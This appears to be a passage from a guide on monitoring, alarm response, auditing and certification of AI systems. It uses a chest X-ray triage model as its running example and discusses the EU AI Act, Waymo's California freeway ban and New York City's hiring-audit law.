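The group also has to keep the same measure from month to month, because an organisation that has not chosen one beforehand can pick whichever gives a favourable result. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the dispute over COMPAS, an American tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found unequal false positive rates for Black and White defendants, while the developer replied that the scores were equally well calibrated.

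Averages are nearly useless for detecting attacks, because an attacker who alters one X-ray a week will not noticeably change a chart of 58 daily flags. The group should compare each image's fingerprint when it leaves the scanner and when it reaches the model. It should also look for anyone submitting many slightly different versions of the same image, which may be an attempt to find an adversarial example.

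To monitor safety, the group should measure how long patients with a collapsed lung wait, since the model is meant to shorten that wait. It should also repeat the fallback test, perhaps every three months, because the radiologists on duty may never have worked without the model.

Privacy limits what the group can log. Every monitor described so far needs some record of patients, and according to research reviewed by Rao and colleagues, timestamps and activity details can identify people even without names. The log can contain the score, the model version, the time and a coded reference to the image, while the image itself stays in the hospital's archive. The provider usually needs only weekly counts. Even these can reveal something about a patient if a table contains a single 90-year-old at a small site, so the group should merge very small cells.

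Deleting records early can also breach the AI Act. Article 26, as adopted in 2024, requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatically generated logs that are under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. But data protection law forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary. A reasonable plan would be to keep individual entries until the labels have arrived and the legal period has passed, and then keep only the counts.

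Accountability requires a record of each alarm, including who received it, what they found and what they decided. If an alarm goes to a shared mailbox, no one in particular is responsible for responding. The group can check whether anyone responds, and how quickly, by triggering an alarm without warning.

### Responding to an alarm

One workshop participant told NIST that it was unclear what the plan is once a monitor detects something unusual. The group should write that plan before release, with a named person for each level:

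| Level | Trigger | Who acts | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Flags outside 37 to 80 on one day | Hospital's IT manager | Check scanners, files and recent updates within a working day |
| Warning | More than 60% portable images, or eight or nine misses in a block of 50 cases | Head of radiology and the provider | Review the missed images and decide on further tests within a week |
| Stop | Ten or more misses in a block of 50, 75 unflagged images in a row, or signs of tampering | Radiologist on duty, then the medical director | Return to the usual reading order at once, and restart only with the director's approval |

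The radiologist on duty needs the authority to stop the model without asking anyone, because faults also occur at night. The decision to restart it can wait for the medical director.

Stopping the model would disadvantage patients on fixed scanners, because at a sensitivity of 0.80 the model would still find eight of ten cases. But the group does not yet know why sensitivity has fallen or whether it will fall further, and the usual reading order is a tolerable fallback. A system with a dangerous fallback needs different rules. For example, a driverless car that stops on a freeway may cause a crash.

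Retraining should come after the diagnosis. If an update has darkened the images, the group should correct the update instead of retraining, because a model retrained on dark images would fail again once the images returned to normal. If a guideline has changed, the provider has to relabel old images before retraining, or the model will learn the old rule again. Retraining makes most sense when the inputs have changed permanently and enough correctly labelled examples exist. Automatic retraining at fixed intervals skips this diagnosis and may train the model on the fault that caused the alarm.

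A retrained model is a new version, so the old approval does not cover it. For other changes, the group can go back to the robustness claim, which names the system, its behaviour, the conditions and the criterion. If a change affects any of these, the evidence may no longer apply:

- A new threshold for flags, new weights or different image processing changes the system. The approval ends until the new version has passed its tests.
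- A new scanner model or the first use on children changes the conditions. The approval does not extend to those images.
- A security update to the server should change nothing relevant. The group can confirm this by scoring 200 stored images before and after the update and comparing the results.
- A different mix of approved scanners needs a new calculation but no new approval, as long as every requirement still holds.

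Under the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, which is a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or the intended purpose. For systems that keep learning in use, changes that the provider specified in advance at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. This encourages providers to plan updates early, but a vague plan could let through changes that nobody has properly assessed.

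### Article 72 of the AI Act

Article 72, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to set up and document a monitoring system in proportion to the technology and its risks. The provider must actively and systematically collect, document and analyse data on the AI system's performance throughout its lifetime. The data must allow the provider to evaluate whether the AI system still meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where relevant, the analysis must cover interaction with other AI systems. The monitoring must be based on a written plan, which forms part of the technical documentation.

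Waiting for customers to complain would not be enough under Article 72, but the article prescribes no measure, alarm limit or frequency. Rao and colleagues found that validated methods are still at an early stage. Mondaq's *Monitoring AI Systems in Production*, a legal commentary, describes this gap as particularly relevant because the Act requires monitoring. Until standards fill the gap, a provider's best evidence is probably a plan that assigns each requirement a monitor, a limit and a responsible person.

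The provider must monitor the system after release, but the hospital holds most of the data. Under Article 26, deployers must monitor the system according to its instructions and inform the provider where relevant. They must also suspend its use if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk. The contract should still specify which counts the hospital sends, how often, and how soon the provider must respond. Otherwise, the provider may hear about obvious failures but not about a slow decline in performance.

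The X-ray model would probably not need a separate monitoring system. Where EU product law already requires a monitoring system, as it does for medical devices, providers may add the elements of Article 72 to that system if this gives equivalent protection. These requirements apply from August 2028, but a hospital that starts using a model in 2026 has the same practical reasons to monitor it before then.

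### Waymo's freeway pause and its crash record

In November 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo lost permission to drive on California's freeways despite an excellent crash record. In *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter reports that three of Waymo's cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 on 5 November. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, citing "an imminent hazard to public safety".

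Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides everywhere, which affected five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California ban*). Rides on ordinary streets continued, as did freeway tests with a specialist behind the wheel.

Waymo's record up to June 2026 covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study by the American road safety institute IIHS, covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. Results varied by city, from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where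 the sample was small.

These figures do not contradict the DMV's decision. Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways, so it does not show how the cars compare with human drivers there. The comparison's data also end in June, months before the November incidents. Finally, the figures count only crashes, so they would omit the Route 101 incident, which Waymo said involved no collision or injury, even though a car among road workers is clearly dangerous.

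The company had already responded to the same problem once. As Potter reports, it paused freeway rides in May, and in June it filed a recall report that described more than a dozen entries into closed work zones. It resumed the rides later in the year. The DMV concluded that the earlier measures had not solved the problem. Passengers who switch to human drivers because of the DMV's order may face a higher risk, but nobody can calculate how much higher without comparing the company's cars with human drivers on freeways.

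Outsiders have difficulty monitoring driverless cars because companies must report crashes to the federal government but not the miles they drive. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, which publishes its mileage voluntarily. The researchers also had to remove duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes. They judged that only 22% of the remaining 736 crashes were serious enough for a typical police report. The institute concluded that the current reporting system cannot support continuous monitoring of a large expansion of driverless cars.

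The DMV now wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. For construction zones, the useful measure is the share of closures that a car handles correctly, not miles driven, because a car can drive thousands of miles without meeting a closure. To show with 95% confidence that a car fails at fewer than 1% of closures, the company would need at least 299 independent closures, representative of those its cars will meet, with no failures.

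## Auditing the assessment

A correctly executed test can still support a false claim. Suppose someone had left five X-rays out of the hospital group's test set, all of them collapsed lungs that the model missed. With them included, the model would have flagged 282 of 305 cases instead of 282 of 300. The p-value would be about 0.09 instead of 0.01, and the model would fail its overall requirement. Repeating the test on the 300 images would never reveal the omission, because the model would flag 282 every time. To find it, someone has to compare the test set with the hospital's archive for the same 30 days.

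Testers measure what a system does, approvers decide whether to use it, and auditors judge whether the evidence from every phase supports the claim that it is robust. An auditor may conclude that this claim is unproven without finding anything wrong with the model, for instance because nobody recorded which version the testers used. An audit cannot replace approval, because the auditor does not accept the residual risk on anyone's behalf.

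### When to audit, and who does it

An audit before release can prevent harm, and mistakes are easier to correct at that stage. Audits at fixed intervals, such as once a year, catch slow changes that nobody reported. An audit after a change or an incident can cover only the claims that the change or incident may have affected. For example, if the hospital group buys a new type of scanner, the auditor has to check the test data again but probably not the contract with the provider.

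Internal auditors know the organisation and can often see everything, but they work for the people whose decisions they judge. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) points out that organisations also rarely share the results of internal audits with outsiders, which makes these audits less credible. A hired outside firm is more independent, although the organisation it audits chooses and pays it. A recognised body has checked an accredited auditor's competence and impartiality, but the audited organisation usually still pays. Public auditors don't depend on the organisation's money and may have legal powers to demand records, but they often have too few specialists.

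Independence is therefore a matter of degree, and the audit report should let readers judge it. Owotogbe and colleagues want the report to state who selected and paid the auditor, whether the auditor helped develop or operate the system, and whether any other relationship could influence the conclusion. A company should also commit to one auditor in advance. Otherwise, it could hire several and publish only the most favourable report, just as a provider could repeat a failed test until the model passes. For the X-ray model, the hospital group should choose the auditor, and the fee should not depend on the result.

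### The steps of an audit

The auditor defines the claim and the scope before choosing a test, because a test chosen only because it is available may not match the claim. For the X-ray model, the claim could be that the approved version finds more than 90% of collapsed lungs on adult X-rays from fixed scanners. The scope lists what the audit covers, such as the model, the worklist and the monitoring, and what it leaves out, such as the security of the hospital's network.

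Next, the auditor collects the records: the test protocol, the list of data versions, all the results (including failed tests), the approval record and the alarms. A missing record counts as a finding. The auditor should request complete sets of records, so that nobody can tidy up a few files beforehand.

The auditor then repeats selected tests. Scoring the stored test images again should produce the same flags, and if it doesn't, the version or the settings have changed. The auditor can also test the model on 50 new cases, which are enough to expose a badly inflated result but too few to prove that the sensitivity exceeds 0.90. The hospital sees about seven collapsed lungs a day on fixed scanners, so collecting these cases would take about a week. If the model's true sensitivity on these scanners is 0.97, it has less than a 2% chance of missing five or more of the 50. If the true sensitivity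 is only 0.85, that chance is almost 90%.

The auditor then traces a sample of decisions from start to finish. For a flagged X-ray, for example, the auditor finds out which scanner took it, which model version scored it, whether the approval covered that scanner and when a radiologist opened it. As in the accountability tests, the auditor chooses the sample and includes some known mistakes.

The report gives a conclusion for each claim (supported, contradicted or not shown), together with the evidence and its limits. If the auditor could not see the training data, they have to state this next to every conclusion that depends on it. In the final step, follow-up, each finding needs an owner and a deadline, and the auditor repeats the relevant check after the correction. Owotogbe and colleagues recommend keeping a record of each problem until someone has resolved or formally accepted it.

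### Process audits, technical audits and access

A process audit examines how an organisation works, including its responsibilities, procedures and quality management. A technical audit examines the system itself. Either can miss problems that the other would find. For example, a provider with excellent procedures might sell a model that recognises chest drains instead of collapsed lungs, which a process audit could miss. A technical audit could miss that the provider of a good model has no procedure for noticing when its performance declines.

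What an auditor can establish also depends on access. Owotogbe and colleagues distinguish three kinds:

| Access | What the auditor can examine | Use for the X-ray model | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Measure sensitivity, or add noise to images | Whether test patients were also in the training data |
| White-box | Weights and intermediate calculations | Search more effectively for adversarial examples | Where the data came from and which tests failed |
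| Outside-the-box | Code, data, documents and internal results | Check that the provider split the data by patient | Whether the system in use matches the documents |

For many claims, an auditor would learn more from the provider's records than from white-box access to the model. An auditor can't tell from a model's weights whether the provider tried 20 models on the test set or left out five difficult images. Weights matter most for claims about attacks. For a claim about ordinary performance, it is sensible to combine black-box access to the system in use with outside-the-box access to everything about its development. If the provider refuses either, the auditor should narrow the conclusion instead of assuming that the hidden part is fine.

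### What an audit should cover

*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, by Owotogbe and colleagues, is the most systematic attempt to list what a robustness audit should cover. A meta-requirement states what any such audit should check, such as the quality of the test data, but leaves the method to the auditor.

The researchers found 2,890 records in three academic databases and Google Scholar. Two of them screened the titles and abstracts, which left 606 studies to read in full. Of these, 88 met the criteria and 74 also passed a quality check. From the 74 studies, they derived 43 requirements in 16 categories. They then invited 1,720 people they had found on GitHub and LinkedIn to rate each requirement on a five-point scale, and received 128 usable responses. Comments from these practitioners led the researchers to add a 44th requirement, on components from other companies.

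Of the 5,504 ratings, 81.2% were "agree" or "strongly agree", 12.9% were neutral and 5.9% expressed disagreement. Agreement was highest (88%) for making audit tools compatible with the organisation's existing systems and lowest (72%) for involving stakeholders according to their exposure to risk.

These figures are weaker support than they seem. The 81.2% is a share of ratings, not of people, and respondents could easily agree that an audit should check data quality because they did not have to choose which requirements to drop if an auditor had only two weeks. The respondents were also fairly inexperienced: 57% were between 18 and 24 years old, 40% had less than a year of experience in assessing or auditing robustness, and only a third had taken part in such work. The search may also have missed purely technical studies, because it required words such as "practitioner" and "interview". Deloitte,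 which sells audits, paid for part of the research but had no role in its design or analysis.

The main limitation is that nobody has yet run an audit with these requirements. It is therefore unknown whether they help auditors find more faults, or whether two auditors who used them would reach the same conclusion. They are still useful as a checklist for gaps. The study sorts them by category, but most of them also fit a particular phase:

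| Phase | What the audit should establish |
|---|---|
| Business understanding | The claim names its conditions and exclusions, experts helped to set the criteria early, and someone has considered what greater robustness might worsen |
| Data management | The data cover the relevant groups and rare cases, and their origin, processing and defects are on record |
| Model building | The team has looked for misleading patterns that the model relies on, and has tested whether its countermeasures work |
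| Evaluation | The tests match the claim, their settings are on record, and the team has traced failures through the whole system |
| Approval | Named people decide on corrections and continued use, and it is clear who can stop the system |
| Monitoring | Limits and alarms exist, logs allow someone to reconstruct a failure, and important changes trigger a new assessment |
| Audit | The auditor's access, independence and methods are stated, and someone tracks each finding until it is closed |

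Most of the practitioners' comments were requests for clearer limits. One warned against overburdening low-risk systems, and another against confusing auditing with engineering. The second warning concerns requirements about countermeasures such as adversarial training. An auditor should give credit only for evidence that adversarial training made the model more robust under the conditions in the claim, not for its use alone.

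### What auditors find

Schweighofer and colleagues list typical faults from TÜV Austria's certification audits. Besides the unrealistic goals, incomplete domain descriptions and missing drift controls already mentioned, they include:

- Companies had never checked how the AI Act classifies their system, so they overlooked requirements that apply to it.
- Frames from the same video were in both the training and the test data.
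- Teams reported only accuracy, or used test sets too small for a confident conclusion.
- Developers looked mainly at cases that met their expectations. Some ignored unusual cases that revealed systematic weaknesses, because the overall score seemed good enough.
- Companies did not log when the fallback took over, and did not test the filters for unsuitable inputs separately.
- Nobody was responsible for particular parts of the documentation, or there was no history of changes to it.

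Some of these faults are hard to find by testing the model. If the fallback takes control 30 times a day and nobody logs it, the system may appear to work perfectly. The list has no frequencies, so it doesn't show which faults are most common. It also comes from companies that agreed to an audit, and those that avoid audits may well do worse.

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert et al., 2026) presents a related method that also finds problems through interviews. The paper uses "assurance" to mean an outside review of both the process and its results, ideally at several points during development. The reviewer interviews everyone from managers to affected people and collects data, code and documents. Each aspect of each phase then gets two grades from "lagging" to "industry-leading", one for the process and one for the outcome. The final report places the whole system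 in one of four classes. The lowest is for cases where the reviewer had too little access, so a company can't get a better result by withholding records.

The researchers tried the method on two systems. The first was a tool for tagging business documents at a large private firm, where they interviewed four people. The firm had built it partly because managers wanted to show they were doing something with AI. The second was a system for allocating housing assistance at a public agency, where they interviewed seven people. One of its users wanted to know how the model affected people further down the line but had no way to find out. In one of the projects, the developers had not consulted users properly at the start, and a designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for".

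An accuracy figure doesn't show such problems, and an early review might have saved a lot of money. But both reviews took place late, and by then the firm had already abandoned the document tool. Staff had left both projects, so some early decisions were hard to reconstruct. The researchers collected no data, performance results or documentation from either system, so they tested the part of their method that examines processes, but hardly the part that examines outcomes.

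Six experts who heard a ten-minute presentation of the method found it mostly sound and easy to learn. One could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to an outside review. PwC, a consulting firm that sells assurance services, sponsored the centre that funded the research. The trial shows that outsiders can uncover real problems through interviews, but it does not show that systems improve afterwards.

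### Conformity assessment under the AI Act

Before a provider can put a high-risk system on the EU market, the AI Act requires a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. Article 43, as adopted in 2024, determines who carries it out:

- For most of the sensitive uses in Annex III, including recruitment, education and credit scoring, the provider assesses itself. It checks its quality management and technical documentation, and whether its development and monitoring match that documentation.
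- For biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, the provider may assess itself only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or equivalent specifications from the Commission. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an outside organisation that an EU country has designated for such assessments.
- For products under Annex I, the provider follows the procedure in the relevant product law, which then also covers the AI requirements. These systems count as high-risk only if the product law already calls for an outside assessment, so an outside body is normally involved.

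The Act lets providers of hiring and school admissions systems assess themselves, though Verma and colleagues incorrectly describe notified bodies as evaluating these systems. A company that sells a hiring tool can therefore be the only one to judge the tool's compliance before release, although authorities may investigate later.

The X-ray model would probably need a notified body, because European law places most diagnostic software in a class of medical devices that requires one. Under the Act, that body can ask for the training and test data and run its own tests if the provider's are not convincing. It can also demand access to the trained model, including its weights, but only after other ways of checking have been exhausted and proved insufficient. Starting with outside-the-box access and keeping white-box access as a last resort suits a model whose main risk is poor performance rather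 than attack.

Notified bodies may become a bottleneck. Euronews (2025) quoted a warning in November that countries could not designate them until the necessary national structures existed. Without standards, providers of biometric systems cannot choose self-assessment, which adds to the demand for notified bodies. The later start dates give authorities more time. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that an older system will also need a conformity assessment if it loses its exemption through a significant design change.

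### New York City's hiring law

New York City has required audits of hiring algorithms since July 2023, so the effects of such a law can now be studied in practice. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* describes the law, Local Law 144, as one of the first in the world to require an independent bias audit of an algorithmic system. An employer that uses such a system for hiring or promotion must have it audited every year, publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants.

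The audits compare how often a tool selects people from different groups. The impact ratio is

selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the law sets no limit, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool.

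In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search for the required documents from 391 employers. Only 18 employers (about 5%) had published an audit, and 13 (about 3%) had published a notice for applicants. The rest did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such tools, and employers have a lot of discretion in deciding whether the law covers theirs. An outsider who finds no documents therefore can't tell whether an employer is exempt or ignoring the law.

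Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. This could mean that hiring tools are mostly fair, but employers with bad results also had a reason to decide that the law did not apply to them. Suppose 100 employers commission audits, 40 get a ratio below 0.8, and all 40 publish nothing. Every published audit would report a ratio of at least 0.8, even if every auditor had worked honestly.

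The city's enforcement did little to correct this. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city department responsible. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the comptroller's team examined 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, where the department had found one. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the review called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its checks. The department had particular trouble when employers disclosed nothing. This is a serious weakness because applicants who do not know that an algorithm rejected them have no reason to complain.

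*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department has agreed to adopt most of the recommendations. The comptroller's review, itself an audit, worked better than the audits it examined. Its team had official access and repeated the department's own checks.

The New York evidence covers whether audits happen and become public, but not whether the 18 published audits were accurate or led any employer to change a tool. A better law would require employers to register every tool they use, including those they consider exempt, so that missing audits would be visible. It would also specify what must happen after a bad result.

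### For and against certification

A certificate summarises an audit in a form buyers can recognise at a glance. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) argues for independent certification on economic grounds. If buyers cannot tell a carefully tested system from a less carefully tested one with similar advertising, they won't pay more for it, and careful providers lose money. Voluntary disclosure does not solve this, because a company that discloses its weaknesses helps competitors and anyone who might sue it. In a survey cited in the paper, 73% of 56 venture-capital practitioners expected companies with stronger responsible-AI practices to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess AI risks as good.

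Certification can spread without a law, as it did with SOC 2 reports, which are independent assessments of how a company protects data. Once business customers began to demand these reports, suppliers had little choice but to provide them. The paper also compares ten existing instruments, including the AI Act and a Swiss consumer label, none of which requires evidence that a system benefits anyone.

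Papakonstantinou and colleagues answer two objections to certification. The first is that companies lack the necessary measurements. They reply that leading AI developers already produce most of the evidence, and that a basic certificate could start from it. This is less convincing for a small provider of medical software, which may have no team to run simulated attacks. The second objection is that binding law is more legitimate. They reply that law sets a minimum, while certification can adapt faster and reward companies that do more than the minimum. Their publisher, the Digital Trust Council, advocates certification, and its examples from other industries do not show that certificates would work for AI.

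There are also good reasons to doubt certification. A certificate applies to one version at one time, but customers may read it as a judgement of the product in general. Certifiers that depend on the companies they certify may become lenient, as the paper acknowledges. Kim and colleagues worry that companies may use such reviews for show. The technical basis is also unfinished. In September 2025, Schweighofer and colleagues found that existing accredited schemes focused on management or on individual aspects of performance, partly because technical methods were still changing quickly.

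How much a certificate is worth depends mainly on how often bad systems get one. Suppose that 30% of the systems on a market are inadequate. A strict certifier passes 5% of these and 80% of the good ones, so the share of certified systems that are inadequate is

0.3 × 0.05 / (0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.026

or less than 3%. A lenient certifier that passes 50% of the inadequate systems and 95% of the good ones leaves a share of about 18%. Providers would prefer the lenient certifier, whose certificate is easier to get, and buyers can't see the difference unless somebody publishes how many applicants fail.

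Certification is worthwhile where the criteria are public, the certifier reports its failure rate and the certificate expires when the system changes. Otherwise, it may do harm by making buyers less careful. Either way, the hospital group should ask for the full audit report, because a certificate for fixed scanners at another hospital is weak evidence about its own portable ones.

### Questions about the X-ray model

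Suppose that an auditor arrives at the end of the model's first six months, before the medical director decides whether to renew the approval. The claim is that the model finds more than 90% of collapsed lungs on fixed scanners, and that the hospital has kept to the conditions of the approval. The auditor could ask:

| Record | Question |
|---|---|
| Requirements | Did the group set the thresholds of 0.90 and 0.85 before it saw any results? |
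| Archive | Do the 30 test days contain any collapsed lungs that are missing from the test set? |
| Patient codes | Are any test patients also in the training data, and how many patients do the 210 positive images from fixed scanners come from? |
| Missed cases | Who reviewed the 18 missed images, and how well did the model do on patients without a chest drain? |
| Test history | How many model versions did anyone try on the test set? |
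| Approval record | Does the fingerprint of the model in use match that of the approved version, and did the medical director answer every objection? |
| Worklist | Has any flag on a portable image ever been visible to radiologists? |
| Alarm log | Does it contain the unannounced test alarm, and who responded? |
| Portable test | Did the group wait for all 360 cases before it calculated the result? |
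| Waiting times | Do patients with a collapsed lung now wait less time than before, and do other urgent patients wait longer? |

If some test patients were also in the training data, the auditor could exclude them and recalculate the sensitivity. If the fingerprints don't match, the test results are for another model, and the hospital should return to its usual reading order until somebody has tested the model in use. If the group looked at the portable results after 200 cases and stopped testing because they were good, the planned significance level no longer holds, and the claim about portable scanners remains unproven.

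The sensitivity claim does not cover the waiting times, but the auditor should still report them, because before signing again, the medical director needs to know whether the model helps patients.
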